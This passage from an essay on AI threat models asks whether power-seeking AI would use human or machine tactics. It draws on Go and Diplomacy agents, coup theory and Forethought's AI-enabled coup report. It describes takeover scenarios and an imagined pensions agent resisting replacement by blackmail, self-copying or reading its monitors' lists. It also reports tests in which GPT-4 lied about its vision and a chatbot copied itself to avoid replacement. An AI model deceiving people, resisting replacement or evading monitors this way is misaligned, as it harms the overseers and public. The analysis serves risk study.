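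So almost all the text could come from the base model, while a few choices it would not have ranked first improved the answer. A plan could change in the same way. An agent might have learned from human writing how to write to suppliers, start a program and compare prices, and need only one unusual decision at the start to hand the work to 500 copies of itself.

Cai and colleagues gave models a small number of worked examples from a teacher, chosen from problems at or just beyond the limit of what each model could solve, and then continued with reward training. This raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reward training had lowered it by 0.5 points. The models learned the new ability from the examples, and reward training made it reliable. A model could learn a machine-style plan in the same way,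 from a developer's demonstration.

The dispute matters less than it seems for plans about power, because even training that only favours what a model already has can turn a rare plan into the usual one, and people have already written about AI systems that copy themselves. But Yang's results do weaken the strongest version of the view that reward training moves models away from human plans. Eight attempts would almost always miss a plan that appears once in 10,000, so if training had often made such rare solutions common, Yang's measure would have counted them as reach. Yang found very little reach. However, the models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the problems were in mathematics and physics, so training on a much larger scale may produce more.

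### Go with and without human games

Go programs are the clearest case of reward training going beyond human practice. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players from 100,000 amateur games (Quanta Magazine, 2017), then improved by playing against itself. In its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo startled commentators with move 37 of the second game. According to the AlphaGo team's statement, which History of Information reproduces, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing that move.

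That is the same figure as in the invented example, and it shows that a program that starts from human play can choose a move its training data made very unlikely. But Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win, also had a 1 in 10,000 chance, so a rare move can still be one that a human finds. AlphaGo began by copying amateurs, so a Go player quoted by Google Arts & Culture goes too far in describing its decisions as free of human tradition.

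The description fits AlphaGo Zero better. It knew only the rules and started with random moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. The two programs also differed in design, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of training on human games.

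Two other comparisons come closer. Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict expert moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. After 40 days of training, a larger AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had the same algorithm and network design, but it also used human games and hand-made features.

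AlphaGo Zero nevertheless rediscovered much of human Go. It found standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later favored variations that nobody had known. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in its training. The program found many human ideas without human data because those ideas work, so a plan that looks human is weak evidence that a system copied it from people.

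### Diplomacy and the need for human partners

Diplomacy is closer to politics than Go, which has two players, fixed rules, a winner at the end and no need for allies. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe, and hardly anyone can win without cooperating temporarily. In the version these researchers studied, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

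In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without any human games. They first needed a way to find rare plans, because a player often has more than 10^20 possible actions in a turn. In one example, only two of the opponent's actions would spoil a player's strong position, and random sampling would find one of them about once in a million tries. DORA instead looked for new actions by making small changes to ones that already seemed good, which worked much better. Researchers can therefore make rare plans easier to find, at least in a game that a computer can simulate exactly.

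In a two-player version of the game, DORA beat top human players, winning 87 percent of the points over 26 games. With seven players, the average score is 14.3 percent. One DORA playing six copies of SearchBot, an agent that had learned from human games, scored only 11 percent. One SearchBot playing six DORAs scored 1.1 percent.

DORA had learned to play well with players like itself. When one army supports another's attack, the two orders have to match exactly, so groups of players settle on conventions. A newcomer with different conventions does badly, however good its moves are. These conventions differed even between training runs of DORA. When the researchers trained a second version from a different random start, each version scored between 3 and 8 percent in games with six copies of the other.

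In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) then built an agent called Diplodocus using a penalty much like the one in the formula above. They call the weight λ (lambda) instead of β, and the penalty measures drift from a model that imitates human players. They entered two versions of Diplodocus, DORA and a fourth agent in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, where each game had one agent and six humans. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, the Diplodocus agents ranked first and third, and DORA ranked 32nd. The margins of error were too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans, but the gap between it and DORA was wide.

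The same paper contains the most direct test of whether human habits fade with further training. An agent called DNVI started with networks that had learned from human games, then trained by playing itself, with no penalty for drifting from human play. Its moves became less and less like human moves as training went on, as this view predicts. After this drift, it scored 15 percent against a mixed group of agents, close to the 13 percent scored by DORA, which had never seen a human game, and far below the 28 and 29 percent scored by the two Diplodocus versions.

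This comparison is more relevant to power than the one from Go, because a plan to gain power over people usually involves people, and a strategy that wins among machines can fail with human partners. That matters more for an AI system that needs a general, a bank and a parliament, which is like a single DORA playing among humans. It matters less for a system that relies mostly on copies of itself, which is like a DORA playing among other DORAs, where outsiders with human conventions lose badly.

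But a system that needs people doesn't have to think like them. During most of a game, Diplodocus chose its own moves with a very small penalty, 0.0001, while assuming that the other players might have penalties of up to 0.1 and so stay much closer to human habits. The fourth agent in the tournament, BRBot, had no penalty on its own moves in training. It learned by playing against imitations of humans and came sixth. Unlike DORA, these agents had practiced against human-like players. An AI system might adopt a plan no human would make and still predict correctly how humans will respond to it.

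### How AI agents do office work

Games are very different from the work that AI agents do now. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared the methods people and agents used on the same office tasks. They hired 48 workers, three for each of 16 tasks, and gave the same tasks to four agent frameworks, each combining a language model with software that lets it act. The tasks included analysing attendance data, predicting share prices, and designing a logo and a company's web page.

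Wang and colleagues found that, on average, 83 percent of the broad steps taken by people and agents matched, nearly always in the same order. They differed in how they carried out each step. People used spreadsheets, presentation software and design tools, where they could see what they were making. Agents wrote programs, even for slides and logos, and used them in 93.8 percent of their work. At the level of finer steps, agents' work matched that of people who also wrote programs 34.9 percent of the time, but matched that of people who didn't only 7.1 percent of the time.

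This resembles a human plan carried out with a machine's advantages. The agents worked in the same order as a person would but acted on the files directly. On tasks that both completed, they took 88.3 percent less time than people. Someone could have predicted the outline of the agents' work from human practice, but not their tools or pace.

The programming habit was not always an advantage. When one agent had to copy figures from photographs of bills, it failed to read them, made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet. The human plan worked better in this case. After the researchers showed an agent how people looked at the bills one at a time and then combined the figures, it did the task correctly. The agents date from 2025, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

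Reward training may not be why the agents preferred programs. Pretraining includes a lot of code, and the companies that built these agents gave them tools for running it. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewarding an agent just for producing an output could encourage it to invent data. But they didn't compare agents before and after reward training, so their study shows that the agents' methods differ from human ones, but not why.

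### Why politics gives training less to learn from

Office tasks are also weak evidence about politics because they are easy to score. Wang and colleagues used programs to check each agent's work at several points, for example by testing whether a file contained the right figures. A developer can run a task like that thousands of times from the same starting point, and the agent gets feedback within minutes on whether a method worked. These are good conditions for finding a plan that appears once in 10,000 attempts.

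A campaign to win over a ministry may take years and happen only once. If it fails, nobody can rerun it with the same officials and a different approach, and if it succeeds, it may be unclear whether the plan or an unrelated scandal was responsible. Reward training needs many attempts whose scores depend on the plan, and real politics supplies few of them. So reward has much less chance to replace what a model learned about politics from human writing.

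Developers could instead train an agent on simulated politics, where it can repeat the same coup every few minutes. But the agent would then learn what works on simulated officials, and DORA's history suggests that this can fail badly with real people if the simulation misrepresents how they behave. Training with good models of human behaviour would work better, as it did for Diplodocus, though Diplomacy, unlike real politics, has fixed rules that every player knows.

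Habits from tasks with clear scores might still carry over to political ones. An agent that has learned to write a program for every office job may also start a political task by writing one, perhaps to sort ten thousand officials by how likely they are to cooperate. If developers reward it for splitting work among parallel helpers, it may do that in political tasks too. Some routes to power also give quick, clear feedback. An attempt to break into a computer system, as in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, usually succeeds or fails within hours. If reward training does move models away from human plans, the change should therefore appear in intrusion long before coalition-building.

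## The view that analysts project human tactics onto AI

Analysts who write threat models learned about power from much the same histories and memoirs that AI models were trained on. An analyst who has studied a dozen coups may look for the signs of a plot in an AI system, even though the system doesn't need to recruit fellow officers. Critics of this habit think it distorts most public discussion of AI risk, but they disagree about whether it makes AI look too dangerous or too safe.

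### Mirror-imaging in intelligence work

Intelligence agencies have long used the term mirror-imaging for a closely related error. An analyst who doesn't know how the other side thinks assumes that it will act as the analyst's own country would. Richards Heuer, who studied how CIA analysts reason, described the error in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Reasoning that starts with "if I were running the Indian Government" is a typical case.

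The best-known example is from 1998, when India's new government tested nuclear weapons and surprised American intelligence. American officials had assumed that the governing party, like many Western parties, might not carry out its platform once in office, and that fear of economic sanctions would deter it. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure, blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set". He gave about equal weight to India's success in keeping its plans secret, and noted that the Indians had avoided the signs they knew American analysts looked for.

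The surprise attack on Israel in October 1973 is closer to the AI case, because analysts misjudged the attackers' means as well as their motives. CIA analysts saw Egypt and Syria mobilising but thought war unlikely, partly because they believed Egypt would first need years to rebuild the air force that Israel had destroyed in 1967. President Anwar Sadat instead planned to hold off Israeli aircraft with Soviet surface-to-air missiles. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) introduces an essay in which Davis, who taught analysis at the CIA, tells this story. An analyst who thinks an AI system can't act until it has recruited allies may similarly be overlooking other means it could use.

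Davis also quotes the supervisor of the analysts who followed the Arab and Israeli armed forces. The analysts had decided not to panic until they saw "X", then put off the alarm until "Y", then waited for "Z", and by the time they saw Z the war had begun. Those signs appeared slowly enough for people to meet and discuss them. An AI system acting on computers could produce all three before anyone had read the first alert.

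Neither Davis nor Heuer thinks analysts can simply stop doing this. Davis points out that experts' expectations are usually right because most events follow precedent, and he compares this kind of analysis to nuclear power plants, which are productive between meltdowns. Heuer accepts that mirror-imaging may be the only option when nobody knows how the other side thinks, but he warns against putting much confidence in the result.

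People are especially likely to attribute human traits to AI. *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds* (Johnson, 2023) draws on a psychological theory of why people attribute such traits to other things. According to the theory, they do so because they know far more about humans than about anything else, and they do it more when they badly want to explain or predict something uncertain. Both conditions apply to a security analyst looking at an AI agent. An AI's use of language adds to the effect. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell remarks in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that nobody imagines Sora, a video generator, scheming to avoid being switched off, because it doesn't talk to us.

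### One premise and two conclusions about danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, gave an early version of the critique for AI in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008). He thought it a mistake to ask what "AIs" will "want", because possible minds vary far more than human minds do. He compared AI to evolution: "Natural selection isn't friendly, nor does it hate you". It has no feelings about any species, yet it has wiped out many. An AI system's lack of human malice is therefore no reason to feel safe. Yudkowsky saw the job as building one particular system whose good effects people have solid grounds to expect, which is much harder than thinking up reasons why AI in general would be kind.

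The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun find the same premise reassuring. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, they argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our own evolution as often violent primates. In their view, intelligence alone doesn't produce that drive. AI systems didn't go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. If we had descended from orangutans, which are largely solitary, we might never have linked intelligence with dominance. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker making the same charge, that predictions of AI seeking dominance project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

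The two sides disagree about whether a system must desire power to seek it. LeCun's critics answered that power and survival help with almost any goal, so a system could pursue them without any drive to dominate. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, similarly told Quanta Magazine that a sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it must survive to do what people asked of it. Mitchell replied that people don't work this way, and that someone asked to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't begin by accumulating the world's resources.

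Mitchell's reply is a good objection to the claim that every intelligent agent must seek power. But it also relies on human behaviour, and if human motives are a poor guide to AI, so is human moderation. People fetching coffee hold back partly because they have other things to do, get tired, and would go to prison for seizing the café. As Carlsmith allows in his version of the coffee example, a system with different standards might also judge the plan differently.

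LeCun and Zador also overlook possible sources of a survival instinct other than evolution. A model that learns to simulate human characters may learn their fear of death too, as the persona selection model would predict. And when they write "whatever goals we set", they assume that developers succeed in setting those goals.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo gave Quanta Magazine a deeper reason for doubt. He argues that a system cares about surviving only if it has to keep itself in existence from moment to moment, as a living cell does. A chatbot's existence doesn't depend in this way on anything it writes. He may well be right about caring, but a threat model is about what a system does, and Mitchell herself accepts that systems with access to a person's bank account could do catastrophic harm "even if they're just role-playing".

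Like most of the evidence about personas, this dispute is about motives, not methods. Even if everyone agreed that a system would seek money, they still would not know whether it would flatter an investor or break into an exchange.

### Missing the copies, or crediting the system with perfect plans

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt wrote four scenarios in which a future AI system causes a catastrophe. They are a useful check on analysts' habit of projecting human tactics onto AI, because only some of them contain anything like a plotter. The imagined system can hack and persuade better than any human, thinks five times as fast, copies itself, and shares what each copy learns with the others.

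In one scenario, a government trains an AI system to launch a cyberattack on a limited set of targets. The system runs copies of itself on the computers it breaks into, and makes smaller versions to fit weaker machines. Some of these smaller versions lose the restriction on targets. They spread furthest because they copy themselves without limit, and they eventually disable computers and phones across the world. An analyst looking for a leader with a plan would not find one, because nobody in this scenario decides to seize anything.

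Another scenario mixes human and machine methods. A user asks an AI system to collect every fact it can find about physics and leaves it running for weeks. The system breaks into computers to run more copies of itself, and a week of work by thousands of copies amounts to about 50 years of thinking. To avoid being shut down, it disrupts power grids and communications. It also manipulates people to gain allies and sow dissent, and might assassinate leaders with hijacked drones. Recruiting allies and assassinating leaders are old human tactics, so an analyst looking for such tactics would recognise the later stages but miss the weeks in which the number of copies grew.

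The opposite error is to assume that an AI's plans will be flawless and have no drawbacks. In a 2025 online discussion of takeover plans, one participant said that people need a simple grand strategy to coordinate around, such as an invasion of northern France. An AI system could hold far more in memory, and its plan "could be 1000 plans at once". The participant had heard that chess programs give themselves away by switching from one line of attack to another with every move.

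One participant pointed out in reply that this assumes planning takes little compute. Language-model agents were particularly weak at medium-term planning and at recovering from mistakes. The first systems capable of serious harm might therefore plan badly, need a lot of compute to plan well, and plan less than a person would. Another participant noted that weak systems will make the first attempts because they will exist before strong ones. Agents have since become better at long tasks, which makes the reply less persuasive about current systems. Planning still uses hardware, however, so an analyst should estimate how much planning a given system can do with the hardware available to it.

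Steinhardt openly makes this assumption in his scenarios. He gives the system human-level planning, though he is less confident that it will have this ability by 2030 than that it will have the others. When he asked specialists to check the details, computer engineers told him that a large AI system running on hijacked home computers would be about 1,000 times less efficient and might need a second or more to produce each token. At one token per second, a 300-token email would take five minutes, and the system would lose the speed advantage that made it frightening. The engineers found it more plausible that the system would take over a data centre. Steinhardt put the chance that something like each scenario is possible at between 3 and 20 percent, and said that looking into the details of hacking and biological weapons had moderately lowered his estimates.

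An analyst can both underestimate and overestimate the same system, because AI abilities are uneven. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious, and that such failures don't show a lack of general ability. Excellent performance on one kind of task doesn't show broad ability either. A defender who sees an agent bungle a simple form may stop worrying too early, while one who sees it find a software flaw in an hour may wrongly assume it has a ten-year plan.

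An AI system that thinks just like a gifted person could still act beyond human scale. *An anthropomorphic AI dilemma* describes a hypothetical in which the most productive quirks of human thought, each developed through one person's private struggles, are "instantly copyable to ten thousand minds".

### Exercises in which a person plays the AI

Heuer recommends role-playing as one way to avoid mirror-imaging. Analysts have to act the part in a group, with colleagues in the other roles, rather than simply imagine how a foreign leader will react. A useful game needs only a day and one invented intelligence report to start the action. It doesn't produce a right answer, but it usually makes the players see some things differently.

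Groups that study AI risk use the same method. The AI Futures Project, for example, runs tabletop exercises about AI crises in which people play governments, companies and the AI systems themselves. An AI system is harder for a person to play than a foreign minister, who is also a person. The player has one voice and one train of thought, and takes turns at the same pace as everyone else. The other players are at the table, ready to bargain, while the computer networks exist only in the organiser's description, so the player will tend to make deals and bluff. If the "AI" then wins by playing two governments against each other, the exercise has shown how a clever person behaves among other people, not necessarily how an AI would behave.

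Organisers can reduce the problem by having several people play copies of the system, with a shared notebook that the other players can't see. They can also allow the AI side many moves for each move by a government, and have someone who knows computer security decide what each move achieves. An AI model could play the part instead, but it may imitate fictional AIs from its training data. Organisers should report who chose the AI's moves, what the alternatives were, and whether the player's habits may have shaped the result, because readers need this to distinguish a forecast about AI from what the player imagined.

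In a famous experiment with GPT-4, the researchers gave the model the plan to use a human helper, according to transcripts that Quanta Magazine consulted. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told several audiences that GPT-4, unable to solve a captcha (the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots), hired a human through the job site TaskRabbit and claimed to have impaired vision when the worker asked whether it was a robot. His account makes it sound as though the model thought of an old human method, getting a helper by deceit. In the transcripts, the researchers told the model to hire a human, named the site, and supplied a false name and a credit card. They also prompted it when it lost track of the job. The model did make up the excuse about its vision.

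Researchers can also supply machine-style plans. The essay gives a similar account of an Apollo Research test in which a chatbot copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. Its instructions were to pursue its goal at all costs, and a company email in the test described how it might make the copy. Someone who cites the first experiment as proof that AI systems manipulate people, or the Apollo test as proof that they escape by copying themselves, is partly citing the researchers' own ideas about what an AI would do.

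### What happens when a company calls its AI an employee

There is little experimental evidence on how comparing AI to humans affects the people who oversee it. The closest study is *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on office work that measured how carefully managers checked documents, not how well they judged threats. Of the 1,261 human resources and finance managers surveyed, about 31 percent said their leaders presented AI as a teammate or employee, and 23 percent said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts.

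The managers then all received the same five documents, which contained deliberate errors, and had 20 minutes to review as many as they could. The researchers told one group that the drafts came from an AI tool, a second that they came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and a third that they came from a human employee called Alex. The final analysis covered 813 managers.

Across the whole sample, the label made no significant difference to any main outcome. It had an effect only among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their charts. In that group, managers who believed ALEX-3 had written the drafts scored about 16 percent lower on accuracy than those who believed the drafts came from a tool. The score combines how many errors a manager caught with how many of the flagged items were really errors. The managers who believed ALEX-3 had written the drafts were also 22 percentage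 points more likely to request an additional review when doing so could cost them money. They assigned 9 points less responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system.

Some accounts don't mention the subgroup in which the effect occurred. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* reports that managers found 18 percent fewer errors when the AI was "framed as an employee", but gives only the size of the whole study. If the subgroup made up 23 percent of the final sample, as it did in the survey, it had about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each label. The organisations had also chosen for themselves whether to put AI on the chart. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI did not explain the pattern, but the group is so small that the experiment should be repeated.

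Managers who believed that a human called Alex had written the drafts showed no comparable drop in accuracy, so the problem may not be that managers treat AI like a person. If they had treated ALEX-3 like a human subordinate, they would presumably have checked its work properly. In The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work*, Emma Wiles suggests that people see a human subordinate's mistakes, or a tool's, as their own, but an AI employee's mistake seems to be somebody else's problem. According to Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, one manager in the study explained an error by an agent named Kevin by asking "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

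For threat assessment, the experiment suggests at most that giving an AI a human label can change who feels responsible for checking. A security team that thinks of an agent as a colleague might leave the agent's activity logs for someone else to check, but nobody has tested that.

### The same system assessed from two lists

A defender who starts from human history will watch for different things than one who starts from the AI's capabilities. Suppose a pensions agency uses an AI agent to maintain its payment software and plans to replace it next month. The agent can change code on 400 servers, read and send staff email, and run up to 200 copies of itself, each writing 100 tokens a second. A security officer makes two lists of ways it might resist, one based on history and the other on what the agent can reach and how fast it can act.

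| | Starting from historical tactics | Starting from access, speed and copies |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Whom could it win over, threaten or deceive? | What could it change, how fast, and in how many places at once? |
| Warning signs | Messages asking staff for secrecy; searches through personal files; staff who suddenly campaign to keep the agent | Copies that no task needs; new passwords or access keys; edits to backups or logs; connections to unfamiliar servers |
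| Where the signs appear | Reports from staff, the agent's emails | Server records, hardware bills |
| Likely false alarm | A polite question about the replacement date | A month-end payment run that needs 150 copies |

If the agent finds evidence of an affair and threatens one manager, the historical list catches it. The second list would probably miss it, because sending one email from one copy is an ordinary use of access the agent already has. If the agent copies itself to an outside server overnight, only the second list catches it, since no member of staff has noticed anything that would match the historical list.

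Each list covers only part of the most instructive case. Suppose the agent writes a different threat or plea to each of the agency's 3,000 employees. At 300 tokens per message, 200 copies of the agent would finish in 45 seconds. An officer using the historical list would expect threats but rely on an employee to report one, and by then every message would have been sent. With the second list, the officer would see the burst of copies and email as it happened, but not what the messages were for. An officer with both lists could limit how many messages the agent can send per minute, which neither list suggests on its own.

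Both lists are less useful if the agent knows what is on them. Before its tests, India's government knew which signs American analysts looked for and avoided showing them. This agent reads staff email, so it can read either list if the officer circulates it by email.

A better list also helps only if people act on it. Heuer cites a study by Abraham Ben-Zvi of five surprise attacks that intelligence services failed to foresee. Whenever reports of preparations contradicted the analysts' broad assumptions about the enemy, the analysts kept their assumptions. An officer who is sure that the agent has no wish to survive may dismiss fifty unexplained copies as a software fault, and that explanation will usually be correct.

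### Can anyone test a list of powers?

Defenders of human analogies can reasonably reply that analogies lead to predictions people can check. For instance, if AI agents respond to threats as cornered officials do, they will sometimes try blackmail, and researchers in the blackmail study counted how often they did. By contrast, the claim that a future system will have "superhuman persuasion" and "think faster than any human" seems compatible with any result, because if nothing happens, its proponents can say that the system was waiting or wasn't yet powerful enough.

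In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Rao thinks that much talk of superhuman traits is easy to understand but means nothing, like the sentence "water is triangular". Rao prefers to think about AI in terms of time, but grants that this model might be nonsense as well.

The complaint is fair to lists that contain only adjectives. It doesn't apply to the pensions officer's second list, which contains measurable quantities. The officer can count copies, time how long a thousand emails take, and hire testers to find out which systems the agent's credentials give access to. Steinhardt's scenarios also became testable once he put numbers on them, and the engineers' factor of 1,000 counted against his story.

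Analogies are harder to test than they look, because an analyst can nearly always find a historical case to fit the outcome. An agent that accepts replacement can be compared to a loyal servant, and one that resists can be compared to a usurper. The blackmail test was informative because researchers fixed the situation in advance, but it gave the agent few options other than human ones.

Vincent Carchidi, who writes about AI and military education, gives the best argument for keeping human analogies anyway. In Carchidi (2025), *The Evolution of How We Interpret (and Misinterpret) AI*, he says people have "one data point about what constitutes fully autonomous behavior: themselves", and they should study it. One case is better than guesswork about minds in general. But it is a much better guide to what an agent might attempt than to how many places it will attempt it in, and an agency can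 replace guesses about the number of places with a measurement.

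## The view that human playbooks still apply because power is held over people

We can judge what an AI system can do to computers by counting its copies and servers, but the institutions a plotter would want to control depend on people. A law has force because officials and police act on it, and money is useful because sellers accept it. An army that ignores its orders gives its commander no power. Anyone who wants to rule needs large numbers of people to cooperate or at least stay out of the way. If that is right, human history remains the best guide to power, whether the planner is a human or an AI system.

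History records what has worked on people, and a system with no human habits would still have to find something that works on them, so this argument does not depend on how AI models think. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered human corner sequences because they work, and a system that had never read a political memoir might rediscover bribery for the same reason. The argument also avoids mirror-imaging, because the analyst uses human experience to predict how the humans, not the AI, will respond.

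### Why soldiers back the side they expect to win

The argument is most surprising for military coups, which look like contests of force. For *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, whereas other writers had treated it as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election, which the more popular side wins. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes the book's definition of a coordination game, in which everyone has an incentive to do what the others are doing, so each person's choice depends on beliefs about the rest.

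An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A garrison commander must choose a side. Ending up on the losing side costs 10, for prison or worse, and ending up on the winning side costs nothing. The commander also dislikes the plotters, so joining them costs an extra k. If the commander thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, the expected costs are:

joining the coup: 10 × (1 − p) + k

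staying loyal: 10 × p

Joining is the better choice for a commander when p, the chance of success as he sees it, is greater than (10 + k) / 20. A commander with no preference between the sides (k = 0) joins if he puts that chance above 50 percent. One who dislikes the plotters a fair amount (k = 2) joins above 60 percent. A broadcast that raises both commanders' estimates from 30 to 70 percent therefore leads both to join without changing their politics.

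Their estimates depend mostly on what other commanders will do, and the others are making the same calculation. If ten commanders each expect the rest to stay loyal, all ten stay loyal and the coup fails. With the same garrisons and weapons, all ten join and the coup succeeds if each expects the rest to join. Firepower therefore matters mainly through its effect on what the commanders expect.

Using the weapons can backfire. Officers told Singh that they were unwilling to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause, and Singh sees heavy violence during a coup as a sign that the plotters are weak. Even Edward Luttwak, whose handbook *Coup d'État* is the classic account of coup tactics, describes guns as "an aid to persuasion" and notes that coups rarely succeed if the plotters use them much.

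The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 fits this account well. Orbach (2017) summarises the case in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a review of Singh's book. The plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but the supporters spread the story that the plotters were feeble old generals whose troops were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey, and called off the attack on parliament at the last moment.

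Plotters therefore try to make success look certain. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, a radio interview after the failed Turkish coup of 2016, Singh explains that plotters seize the main television and radio stations, shut down the rest and announce that they have already won. A general who makes the announcement in person is more convincing than a newsreader, because viewers assume nobody would take such a risk without expecting to win. The Turkish plotters instead had a newsreader read an anonymous statement, and President Erdoğan then appeared on a channel they had failed to shut down.

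A broadcast also creates common knowledge, meaning that every commander who sees it knows the others have seen it too. Singh points out that Twitter spreads information well but privately, so readers can't be sure who else has read a post.

Critics think Singh underrates loyalty and belief. Orbach notes that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and offers two counterexamples from outside the period Singh studied. In Japan in 1936, some undecided officers were leaning towards a rebellion until the emperor, whom they considered divine, ordered the army to suppress it. In Germany in 1944, the conspirators' claims of universal support stopped sounding credible once officers learned that Hitler was alive. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz adds that the Turkish plotters failed even though they had captured major broadcasters.

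The invented example can fit both of Orbach's cases. If k reaches 10, the commander won't join even a coup that is certain to succeed, which is roughly the position of a Japanese officer asked to defy a divine emperor. In the German case, ideology lowered p, because nobody believed the army would follow the conspirators while Hitler lived. Singh's theory therefore seems right about how most officers calculate but incomplete about what they take into account. Any plotter would also need to know what a particular army holds sacred.

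### An AI system as the plotter

An AI system could send every officer in an army a tailored message at the same time, but a single broadcast might work better if the aim is to make everyone expect the same outcome. An officer who receives a private message doesn't know what the others have received, and two officers who compare messages and find different stories will trust neither.

The system also can't appear on television in person and doesn't risk prison, so its announcement that the coup had succeeded would lack what makes a general's announcement convincing. It could recruit a real general, which is the first step in the human playbook, or forge a video of one, but the real general could publicly deny the forgery.

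These difficulties apply only while officers make the decisions. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to take over a state, shares the human-playbook view's premise that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to govern and workers to run the economy, and that any of them may refuse. But Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI could do this work instead, so a ruler would no longer need their consent.

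Forethought describes three ways this could happen:

- Leaders could openly give AI systems in the army or government an overriding loyalty to themselves.
- Someone at an AI company could build in a secret loyalty that testers miss.
- A few people could have sole access to AI systems that are far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

In all three, the plotters are people using AI. But Forethought adds that if their AI system secretly had its own goals, it might take power from them after the coup succeeded.

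The army would not have to be fully automated for this to work. Past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the other forces didn't intervene, and Singh's theory is about whether they do. A few thousand loyal robots would make a usurper's opening moves more reliable, since they can't lose their nerve as the Soviet plotters' troops might have. But if there were a large human army nearby, the usurper would still have to convince its officers that resistance is hopeless.

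In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army's personnel have come to rely on the same AI adviser. A group of officers hacks it and has it tell everyone at once that the coup already has broad support. This serves the same purpose as capturing a radio station, but officers trust the adviser more than the radio. If they know that all their colleagues use the same adviser, the message might even become common knowledge.

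### Votes, factories and other delays

The steps in a bid for power differ in how much they still depend on people and in what limits their speed.

| Step | Who or what can do it now | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a law | Legislators only | The parliamentary timetable |
| Signing an official order | The official | The official's diary and doubts |
| Holding an airport | Soldiers, or robots if armies come to rely on them | Travel |
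| Drafting orders, propaganda and legal arguments | Software | Computing power |
| Sending every officer a message | Software with access to the network | Seconds to send, longer to convince anyone |
| Building a drone factory | Mostly people, with software helping on the design | Construction and deliveries |

Faster thinking speeds up only some steps in a plan. Suppose a plan takes 100 days, 60 of them for research, drafting and argument and 40 for waiting on a shipment and a vote. A system that does the first part 50 times as fast finishes it in 1.2 days, but the whole plan still takes 41.2 days, so it is only about 2.4 times as fast overall. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave the 40 days of waiting, during which someone may notice the plan.

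Forethought accepts that this limit holds for now. Building a serious military force takes many people a long time, so others would see a private army growing and stop it. Forethought expects the limit to hold until AI can do the physical work as well as the design, which would require factories full of capable robots. AI was far from this when the report came out in April 2025, and progress in robots depends on manufacturing as well as on better models.

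A leader with emergency powers can remove political delays, such as the wait for a vote, more easily than physical ones, such as the wait for a delivery. A parliamentary timetable is a rule that people made, so the leader can suspend it in an afternoon, but no decree can make concrete set faster. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and uses the attack to justify emergency powers.

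A good planner would also avoid plans with long waits. If building drones takes a year and hacking an army's existing drones takes a week, hacking is more attractive to a system whose main strengths are in software. Physical limits can therefore slow an AI system to human pace, but they also give it a reason to leave the human playbook wherever a computer controls what it wants.

For now, though, people decide whether to automate an army. Three of Forethought's four routes to a coup with military AI require the state to have deployed such systems already, so ministers, officers and suppliers must have approved them. Anyone who wanted those systems to have the wrong loyalties would first have to lobby, reassure or deceive the people who buy them. If they succeeded, they would have used the human playbook to help create an army to which much of it no longer applied.

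### What works when an AI system argues with people

Persuasion is a good test of the human-playbook view because the target is always a person. If the view is right, the techniques that work for AI should be the ones good campaigners already use.

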